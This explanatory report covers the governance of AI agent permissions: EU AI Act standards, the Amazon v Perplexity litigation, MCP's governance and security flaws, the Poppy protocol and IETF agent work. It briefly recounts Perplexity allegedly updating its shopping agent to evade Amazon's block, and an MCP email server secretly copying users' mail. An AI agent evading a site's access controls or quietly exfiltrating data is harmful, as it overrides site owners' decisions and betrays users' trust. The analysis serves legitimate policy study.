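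Many agent risks have no settled standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. In the EU, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and judges must consider the relevant safety requirements when they decide whether it was defective. Those rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a traveller whose agent only booked a trip for March instead of May.

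### How the AI Act uses standards

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on the presumption of compliance, and a standard earns it in five steps:

1. The legislators write a requirement in general terms. Article 14, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use.
2. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to supply the detail. In May 2023 it sent a request on ten subjects, including risk management, logging and human oversight, to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies.
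3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts, and the national bodies comment and vote on them.
4. The Commission checks each text against its request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard.
5. Under Article 40, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance with its own evidence, but that costs more and is riskier. For some biometric systems, the law lets a maker assess its own product only if it has applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

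Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if nobody accepts its request for standards, or if the standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They are therefore more binding than the standard they replace, which gives industry a reason to finish the standard.

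That reason was not enough to keep the work on time. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, with the drafts far behind, the boards of CEN and CENELEC let small groups finish the most delayed ones and allowed publication without a final vote if the earlier vote was favourable. The draft on quality management was the first to reach public comment, at the end of that month. The new timetable aimed for publication by the end of 2026, to be followed by the Commission's own check.

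In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, giving the missing standards as a main reason. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council approved the delay on 29 June 2026, five weeks before most of those rules were due to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

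A company that would rather have no obligation gains from a slow committee if legislators wait for it, much as IBM lost little from deadlock over OSI. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose. The Commission's first proposal would have increased the gain from delay by starting the rules when standards and guidance were ready, with the two later dates only as outer limits, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

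### What the standards cover for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act. However, most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety parts of regulated products and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that books hotel rooms is in neither group. If the Lisbon hotel used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would fall under employment, which is also a listed area.

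Even for the recruiting agent, the requirements behind the standards answer only part of what a permission protocol has to settle:

| Question | What the high-risk rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is and for whom it acts | Registration of many systems in an EU database | How an agent identifies itself to a website |
| What it may do | A documented intended purpose | Scopes, expiry dates and revocation |
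| When the person must be asked | Someone able to intervene and stop the system | Which actions need approval beforehand |
| What the site allows | Nothing | Whether a site may refuse an agent |
| Who answers for mistakes | Automatic logs | Who pays |

JTC 21 could fill some of these gaps for recruiting agents, for instance by defining what a useful log contains, but it cannot extend the presumption of conformity to subjects the Act does not regulate.

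Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper mismatch between the Act and AI agents. The Act works best when a system has clear boundaries at the time of sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company in the chain has a distinct role. An agent that picks up new tools in the middle of a task meets none of these conditions very well. A standard can specify a test for the recruiting agent as sold, but the following week the hotel may connect it to a payroll system that the test didn't cover.

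Much of the guidance for the large models underneath agents currently comes from a voluntary code of practice, which sets out how model companies can meet their separate duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find the code much more demanding on misuse and cybersecurity than the Act's rules for AI systems. A hotel would benefit only indirectly, since the code doesn't bind the travel company that builds an agent on the model or the site the agent visits.

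### Private texts that are part of EU law

Harmonised standards are voluntary documents written by private organisations, so their legal status was unclear for years. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed the question in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on stone from Irish Asphalt, and the floors and walls cracked because the stone contained pyrite. The parties argued over a harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was "part of EU law". A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and citation in the Official Journal gave the standard legal effects.

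The Court also limited those effects. The presumption helps a product reach the market, but it did not require the Irish judges to accept the stone as good enough under the contract of sale. A company that follows a future standard on human oversight could therefore satisfy a regulator and still lose a lawsuit to a customer it had promised more in a contract.

If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it. Standards organisations normally sell their texts and claim copyright in them. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal materials online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public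 interest in disclosure, since people may need the text to check whether a product meets the law.

The judgment lets people request a harmonised standard from the Commission, but it did not abolish copyright in standards. In late 2024, ISO and the IEC, whose documents form parts of many European standards, challenged the Commission's handling of access in the EU's General Court. JTC 21 also builds on ISO and IEC work, so the dispute affects its texts. The IETF and W3C avoid the problem because their standards are free to read.

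Both rulings improved throughput legitimacy, because judges can now interpret the text of the standards and outsiders can demand to see it. The rulings also made the Commission more careful about which standards it cites. Industry associations have complained that checks are slower and that finished standards are piling up while they wait to be cited.

### Who sits on the committee

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. This suggests that few people on the committee have the job of representing someone like a rejected job applicant. However, a headcount does not measure influence, and a consultant may have no client with a stake in a given clause.

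In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that this method would leave the real choices to standards organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. The final text supports their concern because Article 9 requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", and engineers' ability to measure a risk gives them no special authority to accept it for other people. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that industry's part in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on agents.

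Defenders reply that legislators have already chosen the aims and that companies know which methods work. They can also point to safeguards. The EU pays for organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms to take part, though without a vote. Under a 2022 amendment, only delegates of national standards bodies can make the main decisions on requested standards, so companies cannot vote on them directly. After a standard is published, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and the Parliament or a member state can object to it.

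This defence is convincing for decisions about which fields a log must contain, where the committee's expertise matters most and nobody loses much, but weaker for decisions about how much risk is acceptable. The Commission's reviewers can reject a bad clause, but they work from the committee's draft, and each missed deadline adds to the pressure to have any standard at all.

Legal force also gives companies more reason to try to control the committee that writes a standard. American states and cities routinely turn the National Electrical Code, written by a private fire-safety association, into law. In 1980 the association was about to vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit (tubing that protects wires in walls). Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel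 companies had not broken its rules, although they had circumvented them.

The maker of the plastic conduit sued under antitrust law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company could not claim the immunity that protects people who lobby government. The Court explained that companies may argue for their products in a private standards body but may not fill it with voters who share their financial interest. The jury's award of $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled, stood.

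Microsoft's partners used a similar tactic when they joined Sweden's committee before the vote on OOXML. To use the American remedy, a competitor must be able to prove a loss and pay for a long lawsuit, as the plastic manufacturer could. A traveller harmed by a clause in an agent standard would struggle to do either.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

No statute yet specifies whether a website may block an AI agent sent by one of its customers. A US appeals court came close to addressing this question in 2026, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

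Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before the release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to mark the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within a day to evade it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart.

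The district court found "strong evidence" of unlawful access (quoted in Stockopedia) and on 9 March 2026 barred the assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, suspended the order a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On appeal, the parties disputed who was using Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity compared this to Safari filling in an address at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon answered that the company giving the instructions is the one that gains entry. MediaPost's *Perplexity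 Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon likening Perplexity to someone who posts a bomb and blames the postman. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung remarked that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy" and suggested another, in which the user hands Perplexity a key.

On 4 August the panel ruled for Perplexity. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this to mean a person. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using such a browser. Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

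The panel decided who accessed the site but not whose consent counts. An older Ninth Circuit ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), still bears on the question of consent. Power Ventures, a social media service, had its users' permission to reach their Facebook accounts, but the court held that this was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. The new panel did not overrule that case but found this one different, partly because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Ropes & Gray concludes that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a site from its maker's servers.

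Two agents could therefore book the same Lisbon room on the same instruction and have different legal positions, because one runs in the traveller's browser and the other in a data centre. This distinction is odd because the hotel's reasons for refusing agents and the traveller's reasons for using one are the same in both cases.

The panel wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Courts can enforce such terms. The data company hiQ won the right under hacking law to copy public LinkedIn profiles, but it later lost a claim under LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September that relies on contract law. Amazon also blocked Meta's agent Muse, whose users now see a notice that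 an unauthorised agent breaches terms they accepted.

Contract law shifts risk towards the customer, who agreed to the terms but probably never read them. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, fears that people would have to check for permission before visiting each site. Goldman also concedes that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that site owners need some power to keep out attackers.

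Amazon's best argument concerns openness. It compares agents to delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and it objects that Muse does not identify itself. It told the appeals court that site owners are best placed to guard against an agent's unintended actions, according to MLex (2026). Amazon also has a commercial motive, since it runs its own shopping assistants, and Perplexity accuses it of wanting to keep showing customers advertisements.

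Requiring agents to identify themselves is easy to defend on its own, because a site must be able to recognise an agent to investigate its errors or limit its traffic. But identification also makes it easy for the site to refuse agents, so a rule that requires identification without restricting refusal lets the site decide whether agents get access.

Since 2018, European payment law has required banks to let licensed payment services act on a customer's account when the customer consents, even if the service has no contract with the bank. The service must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank may refuse access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. The comparison with other businesses is limited, since Amazon's store differs from a bank account and a small hotel has a stronger claim than a bank to choose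 which software its customers use. Still, the payment rules show that legislators can give the customer's permission priority while requiring programs to identify themselves.

Someone must still be legally responsible for what the agent does. The Ninth Circuit called the assistant the user's tool, but only for the purposes of hacking law. In a 2024 case cited by Blycha and colleagues, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline responsible instead. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can prove an agent was technically authorised but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. This would make that person easier to find, but a court would still have to divide the loss among the traveller, the hotel and the agent's maker.

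### Reach, delay and borders

The main thing law adds to a standard is the power to bind companies that would rather not follow it. Banks had little wish to open their customers' accounts to competitors, and no working group could have made them. The payment rules bind a bank even if it walks out of a meeting, whereas advertisers could leave the Do Not Track group and carry on as before. Legislators also answer to voters for the result, while the people affected by a working group's standard cannot remove its chair.

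Companies can wait years for the law to give standards force. The payment directive dates from 2015, and its detailed security rules took effect in September 2019. Under the AI Act, the first high-risk obligations will apply more than four and a half years after the Commission requested standards. Legal texts are also hard to correct. The IETF could recommend a safer way to use tokens as soon as its participants agreed on one, but an agency that has written a standard's version number into a rule has to amend the rule to adopt a newer version.

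Lawmakers can limit the damage by establishing the right in law and leaving the format to a document that engineers can revise. The payment rules, for example, required access without prescribing a single interface. Several industry groups then wrote different interfaces, so payment services had to build more connections than a common standard would have required.

Giving standards legal force is harder across borders. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in New York or Lisbon, and an agent may visit sites in five countries to complete one trip. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade promotes common rules by generally requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

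The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing them:

- **Transparency:** the body publishes its plans and drafts in time for comment.
- **Openness:** bodies from all WTO members may take part without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the procedure favours no supplier, country or region.
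- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets a real need and does not distort competition.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- **Development dimension:** poorer countries get real help to participate.

These principles affected the outcome of a 2012 case in which the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat an agreement behind a "dolphin-safe" tuna label as an international standard, because new countries could join only by invitation. The IETF's standards would have a better claim to be international under that reasoning than those of a consortium that reserves decisions for its founders. The IETF would do worse on the development dimension, because few of its authors come from Africa and South America.

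The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to an agent that a company offers as an online service. A government that wanted its own rules for booking agents could argue that no international standard binds it. A hotel chain with sites in 20 countries might then have to satisfy 20 sets of rules about whose approval screen counts.

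## Agent protocols led by companies and foundations

A hotel that wants agents to use its booking system this winter cannot wait for legislators or a European standards committee, so it will probably set up an MCP server, a small program that offers agents tools, such as one for finding a room and another for reserving it. No law requires this, and no standards body has ratified MCP. Anthropic published it, competitors adopted it, and in about a year it became the usual way to connect agents to other software.

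### How MCP spread

Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. Linking ten agents to a hundred hotels this way takes 1,000 connections. If they share one format, each agent and each hotel implements it once, for 110 implementations in total. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and likened it to a USB-C port.

The most important adopter was OpenAI, which announced support for MCP across its products in March 2025. It could have promoted its own format. In the game between two firms, OpenAI would have been the player that sees the other release first and follows. Following was easy because MCP was free and most of its early content, such as how to lay out a request to a tool, only required firms to agree on a convention.

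In its launch statement of 9 December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that used MCP, and counted more than 10,000 published servers. The later figure of 70,000, from February 2026, covers potential servers, so the difference between the two counts does not measure growth. Bucknall and colleagues also cite a count of more than 170,000 tools. None of these figures measures how many of the servers are in use.

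Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation on the day of that statement. The foundation is a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, and it has its own members, budget and charter. At the launch, the payments company Block also contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven as it becomes critical infrastructure for AI". MCP had gained its users through the market before there was a consortium to look after it.

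### Permission rules that arrived late

For its first four months, MCP had no standard way for a restricted server to check an agent's authority. The 26 March 2025 version added OAuth but made it optional. An agent that discovers the Lisbon hotel's server halfway through a task has not registered with it, so the agent lacks the identifier OAuth expects.

MCP first solved this with an extension called Dynamic Client Registration. The agent sends the server its name and the address to which the traveller's browser should return after she logs in, and the server immediately issues an identifier. However, any program can register under any name, and if the server handles the return address carelessly, the traveller's single-use code may go to an attacker. Intercepted codes were among the dangers behind the 96.6% figure from Zhou and colleagues. They tested remote servers that had an authorization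 system, so the figure does not cover servers without one or servers that people run on their own computers. It also does not show how many attackers exploited the flaws.

The November 2025 version recommends a different method, Client ID Metadata Documents. The agent's identifier is now a web address, from which the hotel's server downloads a short file listing the agent's name and permitted return addresses. An impostor can still put "Muse", the name of Meta's agent, in its own file, but cannot publish that file on Meta's domain. The hotel learns who controls the agent's domain, but not whether they are honest.

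MCP's maintainers replaced a weak design in eight months, while the median IETF standard published in 2020 took more than three years. But they kept the old design as a fallback for servers that already relied on it, and the version of 28 July 2026 still includes it. A hotel that set up its server in the summer of 2025 can therefore leave it unchanged, without correcting its mistakes.

The July version also states that "users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". The host application, the program in which the traveller uses her agent, has to implement this rule. Bucknall and colleagues object that MCP leaves safety and privacy to the developers of these applications and to users. The objection seems fair, because a developer could show her one "allow everything" button on the first day and claim to have her consent, and nobody can check whether she understood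 what she had agreed to.

Consent to a tool can also become outdated when the tool changes. One unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked as expected for 15 versions, and then its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. People who had approved the early versions had no reason to check it again. MCP's official catalogue of servers relies on its community to report bad ones and leaves automatic scanning for harmful code to a later release.

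### The dispute over launching servers safely

Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the host application starts them with a command stored in its settings. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official toolkits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore make the computer run harmful commands. One proposed remedy was to let host applications launch only verified servers with a published description.

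Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol's security model treats the settings as trustworthy, so the developer of the host application has to protect them. MCP's security policy now includes this clarification.

Anthropic has a point, since an attacker who can rewrite a program's settings can often do damage in other ways. But thousands of developers build on the official toolkits, and one repair there would protect users of host applications whose developers never thought about the problem. By then, however, the repair would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author wrote the description and host applications were updated to read it. In early 2025, when few servers were in use, this would have been a small job.

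### Who decides what goes into MCP

Two lead maintainers have "ultimate authority over MCP's direction and governance". They hold the post for life and are replaced only if they leave. Six core maintainers under them make the technical decisions. Anyone can contribute, and regular contributors can rise to member and then maintainer, but the project deliberately keeps the number of core maintainers small. Only the two lead maintainers may propose changes to these rules.

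The foundation has two committees of its own. Its Governing Board controls the budget and considers new projects, and its Technical Committee oversees the general technical direction. Companies join at one of several levels, and higher fees buy more influence. The charter allows up to eight "platinum" members, currently AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to each committee. The "gold" members share one seat on the board and have none on the Technical Committee, while "silver" and "associate" members have no seat on either.

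For a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter changes, new rules, a higher cap on platinum members, and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues, describing the charters as of 6 October 2026, name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. If the period runs from the launch, it ends in December 2028.

Some people also hold more than one role. One of MCP's two lead maintainers chairs the Technical Committee, and an MCP core maintainer co-chairs it. Another core maintainer sits on both committees.

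### What two sister foundations do differently

The Linux Foundation hosts other directed funds with the same kind of corporate members. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after software for running programs in data centres, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a toolkit for building AI models. At its launch the Agentic AI Foundation named 8 platinum, 18 gold and 23 silver members. Applying each fund's rules to that membership, with every seat filled, gives these boards:

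| Seats for | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF rules | PyTorch rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gold members | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Silver members | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Others, such as software contributors | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Platinum share | 89% | 47% | 44% |

Under either of the other sets of rules, the eight companies would need one or two outside votes for a majority. Under the current rules, they keep a majority even if three of them change sides. Adding members does not change this. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 new members in February 2026, but the number of seats stayed at nine.

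The other two funds have no cap on platinum members and no startup veto. CNCF also has an advisory board for "end users", organisations such as hotel chains that run its software for their own purposes and do not sell it. Those organisations' customers, such as hotel guests, could not qualify. Active contributors to Kubernetes, CNCF's best-known project, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, like MCP, has a leader for life, but a large enough majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove that person.

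Two funds under the same parent as the Agentic AI Foundation already give contributors or smaller members more seats, which makes it harder to argue that an industry foundation cannot do so. They are therefore a more useful comparison than the IETF, where randomly chosen participants pick the leaders and can remove them. A defender of the Agentic AI Foundation can reasonably say that the IETF is an unusual organisation with decades of established habits.

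### Is the power too concentrated?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that each of these rules might look harmless alone, but that together they give control of MCP to a few technology companies and their employees, whom the wider community can do little to hold to account. They worry that the leaders could steer MCP towards their employers' products, block a feature that would help a competitor, or leave out a safeguard that an employer dislikes. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this position. An obvious test would be whether the leaders accept a format for moving permissions to a rival agent.

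One defence is that a fast-growing project needs a few people with a consistent idea of where it is going. There is some evidence for this. OSI grew unwieldy because its committees included whatever each party wanted, whereas MCP's maintainers changed their registration method within a year. Bucknall and colleagues also allow that concentrated power might help security, since leaders could impose safeguards. But PyTorch shows that a project can have few decision-makers and still have a way to remove them. Some defenders might expect the leaders to share power once growth slows, but the rules set no end date for anything except the startup period, and only two people can propose one.

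Anyone can also contribute to MCP for free, which is an advantage. An engineer who wants a field for a spending limit could submit a proposal without the membership fee her employer might have to pay at the W3C. But the core maintainers can turn it down, and she has no vote on who holds those posts. The chair of the Governing Board has said that the gold members' single seat strengthens "inclusive, community-driven governance". At the launch, that seat represented 18 companies, including Shopify, Oracle, IBM and Ericsson, which probably want different things from an agent.

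Critics can copy the specification and develop their own version, called a fork. Browser makers succeeded with something similar for HTML, but they could implement their version in their own browsers. A fork of MCP would fail unless popular agents supported it, and several of the largest agent makers already sit on the foundation's board. The freedom to fork therefore gives OpenAI or Google some protection against Anthropic, but it gives a hotel almost none against all three. The traveller has even less, since she does not write software and may never have heard of MCP.

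The critique is limited because it rests almost entirely on written rules. Bucknall and colleagues cite no case in which MCP's leaders overrode everyone else to benefit an employer. The closest is the dispute over launching servers, in which Anthropic had respectable reasons. The leaders have also had few rights to allocate so far, because they left host applications to determine when to ask the user for approval. Their permanent tenure would matter much more if a future version specified which purchases need approval and on whose screen that approval counts.

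### Agent2Agent joins the foundation

In August 2026 the foundation took in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents that Google had published in April 2025. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in summer 2025, so the project moved within the same organisation. The traveller's agent can use the hotel's booking tool through MCP and pass the payment on to a second agent through A2A. Core OAuth handles this kind of handoff between agents badly.

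Having both protocols in one foundation could make it easier to pass the traveller's 150-euro limit intact from the first agent to the second. It also gives the same eight companies a say over the foundation that hosts both. Under the charter's wording, Google may now have a claim to a veto as well, if A2A counts as its contribution, although Bucknall and colleagues still name only three companies.

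### Amazon shuts out Meta's agent

Neither MCP nor A2A settles whether a shop must admit a customer's agent. Meta launched Muse, an agent for personal errands and shopping, in early September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely. Meta refused, as MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports, and Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and sees the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

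Amazon's concern about transparency is understandable, given its earlier dispute with Perplexity over an agent that did not identify itself. But a complete block is a crude response, because it stops customers from using Muse to check when a parcel will arrive as well as to shop.

### Meta and Sierra propose something in between

On 6 October, 16 days after the block, Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Sierra sells companies AI agents that deal with their customers. The protocol's home page, Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, complains that companies now either block agents or let them do anything the customer can, while both sides waste effort on detection and evasion. It uses a hotel to show the steps between those extremes:

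1. **Blocked:** the hotel admits no agents.
2. **Search rooms:** any agent may do this.
3. **See reservations:** the agent may do this once the traveller has signed in.
4. **Book a room:** the agent needs her approval.
5. **Full access:** the agent acts as the traveller.

A participating hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website. The file specifies how agents start a session, what they may ask for, and whether to use the website, a programming interface such as an MCP server, or the hotel's own agent. An agent can start looking for rooms without the traveller's account. When it needs the account, the traveller signs in on the hotel's page through OAuth and chooses whether the agent may view information, make changes, or both. The agent keeps this access until she or the hotel revokes it.

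The hotel may also let the agent sign in with her email address and password. That brings back the password sharing that OAuth was meant to end, but the hotel now knows it is dealing with an agent and can restrict what that sign-in allows.

The example on the home page in October had only two scopes, one for reading and one for writing. Version 1.0 followed in mid-November with a more detailed example, which Park (2026) reproduces in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a summary for Korean developers. In it, the company names its own scopes, explains each in ordinary language, such as "See your orders, returns, and bookings", and marks which ones involve personal data and which allow irreversible changes. An agent's maker could use the mark for irreversible changes to have the agent ask the traveller before booking the non-refundable room at 148 euros. As in plain OAuth, however, the hotel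 still decides how finely to divide the scopes.

The protocol is supposed to give both the company and the customer control, but the company decides which agents to admit, how customers sign in and whether agents can change anything. The customer can choose only from what the company allows. Meta and Sierra have thus let a site turn away an agent its customer has authorised. Amazon could publish a poppy.json file and keep blocking Muse. Meta and Sierra probably had to allow this to get shops to take part, since no law requires shops to admit agents in the way that European banks must admit payment services.

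### Who approves a purchase

The fourth step, booking with the traveller's approval, is the least finished. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reported in October that the partners had left payments to a later extension. In November, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still listed as future work. A signed approval would give the hotel evidence that the traveller had agreed to a particular booking. Until signed approvals exist, the hotel has to either trust the agent's report that she agreed or ask her on its own page.

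Early adopters handle approval in their own ways. Turkish Airlines lets agents look for business-class upgrades, which the passenger approves before paying. The financial company Mercury accepts transfer requests from agents but sends the money only after a request passes the approval rules on the customer's account. Both arrangements seem sensible, but because they differ, customers cannot count on the same protection from one company to the next.

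poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison on a website that follows these projects, explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol proves an agent's identity, while Poppy addresses whether the customer has allowed the agent to act on an account, and how far. Visa's protocol therefore does not fill the gap, because a shop can identify an agent without knowing whether the customer approved the purchase. The comparison also lists PACT, a direct rival that the company Decagon launched on the same day as Poppy to address the same consent problem.

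### Backers, absentees and a default setting

The first partners were Genesys, Instinct, NiCE, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. None of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight platinum members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, was on the list, and neither was Amazon's retail business. No partner on the list represented consumers. Sierra announced 35 more "design partners" on 9 October. By mid-November there were more than 100, and their logos included those of OpenAI and Visa.

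A company commits to very little by letting a protocol display its logo. Dina points out that Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's protocol, and large firms can afford to support several protocols until one wins. The announcement of version 1.0 also presented the lender Synchrony as a company using Poppy. Park noticed that the same announcement described Synchrony as still exploring how agents might help customers find products, and reads this as a plan under review.

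Two of the partners have implemented Poppy, which is more effective than only endorsing it. Shopify now publishes a Poppy file automatically for every shop on its platform, and Muse looks for such a file first on every site it visits. Shops and agents did not have to wait for each other, because one company supplied a great many shops at once and another supplied the agent. The large number of participating shops is poor evidence that shopkeepers approve of the terms, since most of them did nothing and some will not know that the file exists.

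Some of the files were also out of date. On 17 November, Park checked three Shopify shops and Mercury and found that all four published version 0.4, which an agent that supported only the new version, 1.0, could not have used. Four sites are a tiny sample, and version 1.0 was only days old. Shopify can update every shop at once, and Meta can keep Muse working with both versions in the meantime, but a small hotel that wrote its own file in October has to notice the change and rewrite the file.

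## Agent permission work at the IETF, W3C, OpenID Foundation and NIST

Meta and Sierra released version 1.0 of Poppy about six weeks after their first announcement. In November 2025, engineers began meeting at the IETF to discuss agents. A year later, the standards bodies had many drafts but no finished standard for what an agent may do, and had spent part of that time working out which group should handle which piece.

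### From a side meeting to a proposed working group

The first meeting, in Montreal, drew 125 people in person and about as many online. In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), one of its two organisers used a restaurant reservation to explain the open questions. The agent needs the diner's credentials to book, and if the restaurant wants money in advance, she has to confirm. The organiser also wondered whether a standard would cause "prompt fatigue", in which people get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

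By March 2026 there were enough rival efforts for the IETF to hold a session in Shenzhen just to sort them out. According to the notes in *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, one participant objected that the organisers had taken security off the agenda, and the chairs replied that speakers could raise it in their own talks. The *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* record that about 100 people, most of them online, attended a separate meeting on agent security that week.

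One of the proposals in Shenzhen covered permissions directly. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026) listed human approval and access tokens with limited powers among the proposal's four subjects. When the proposal returned in July as agentproto, its supporters had left authorization to the IETF's OAuth group and agent identity to WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. They kept a "session" protocol, which would hold together a long conversation between agents, and a framework document to explain how the pieces fit. The slides in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) retain one part of the permission problem, a way to request the user's confirmation through the protocol.

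### The session of 23 July 2026

The supporters used a business trip as an example when they presented their case in Vienna. Halfway through the booking, the traveller tells her agent to cancel the hotel and keep the flight. Several agents at different companies may be working on the trip by then, and the cancellation has to reach the right ones. The supporters argued that the existing web protocols cannot do this.

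At the end of the two hours, the chairs asked for eight shows of hands. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results:

| Question, shortened | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and worth solving? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
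| Is the initial charter scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

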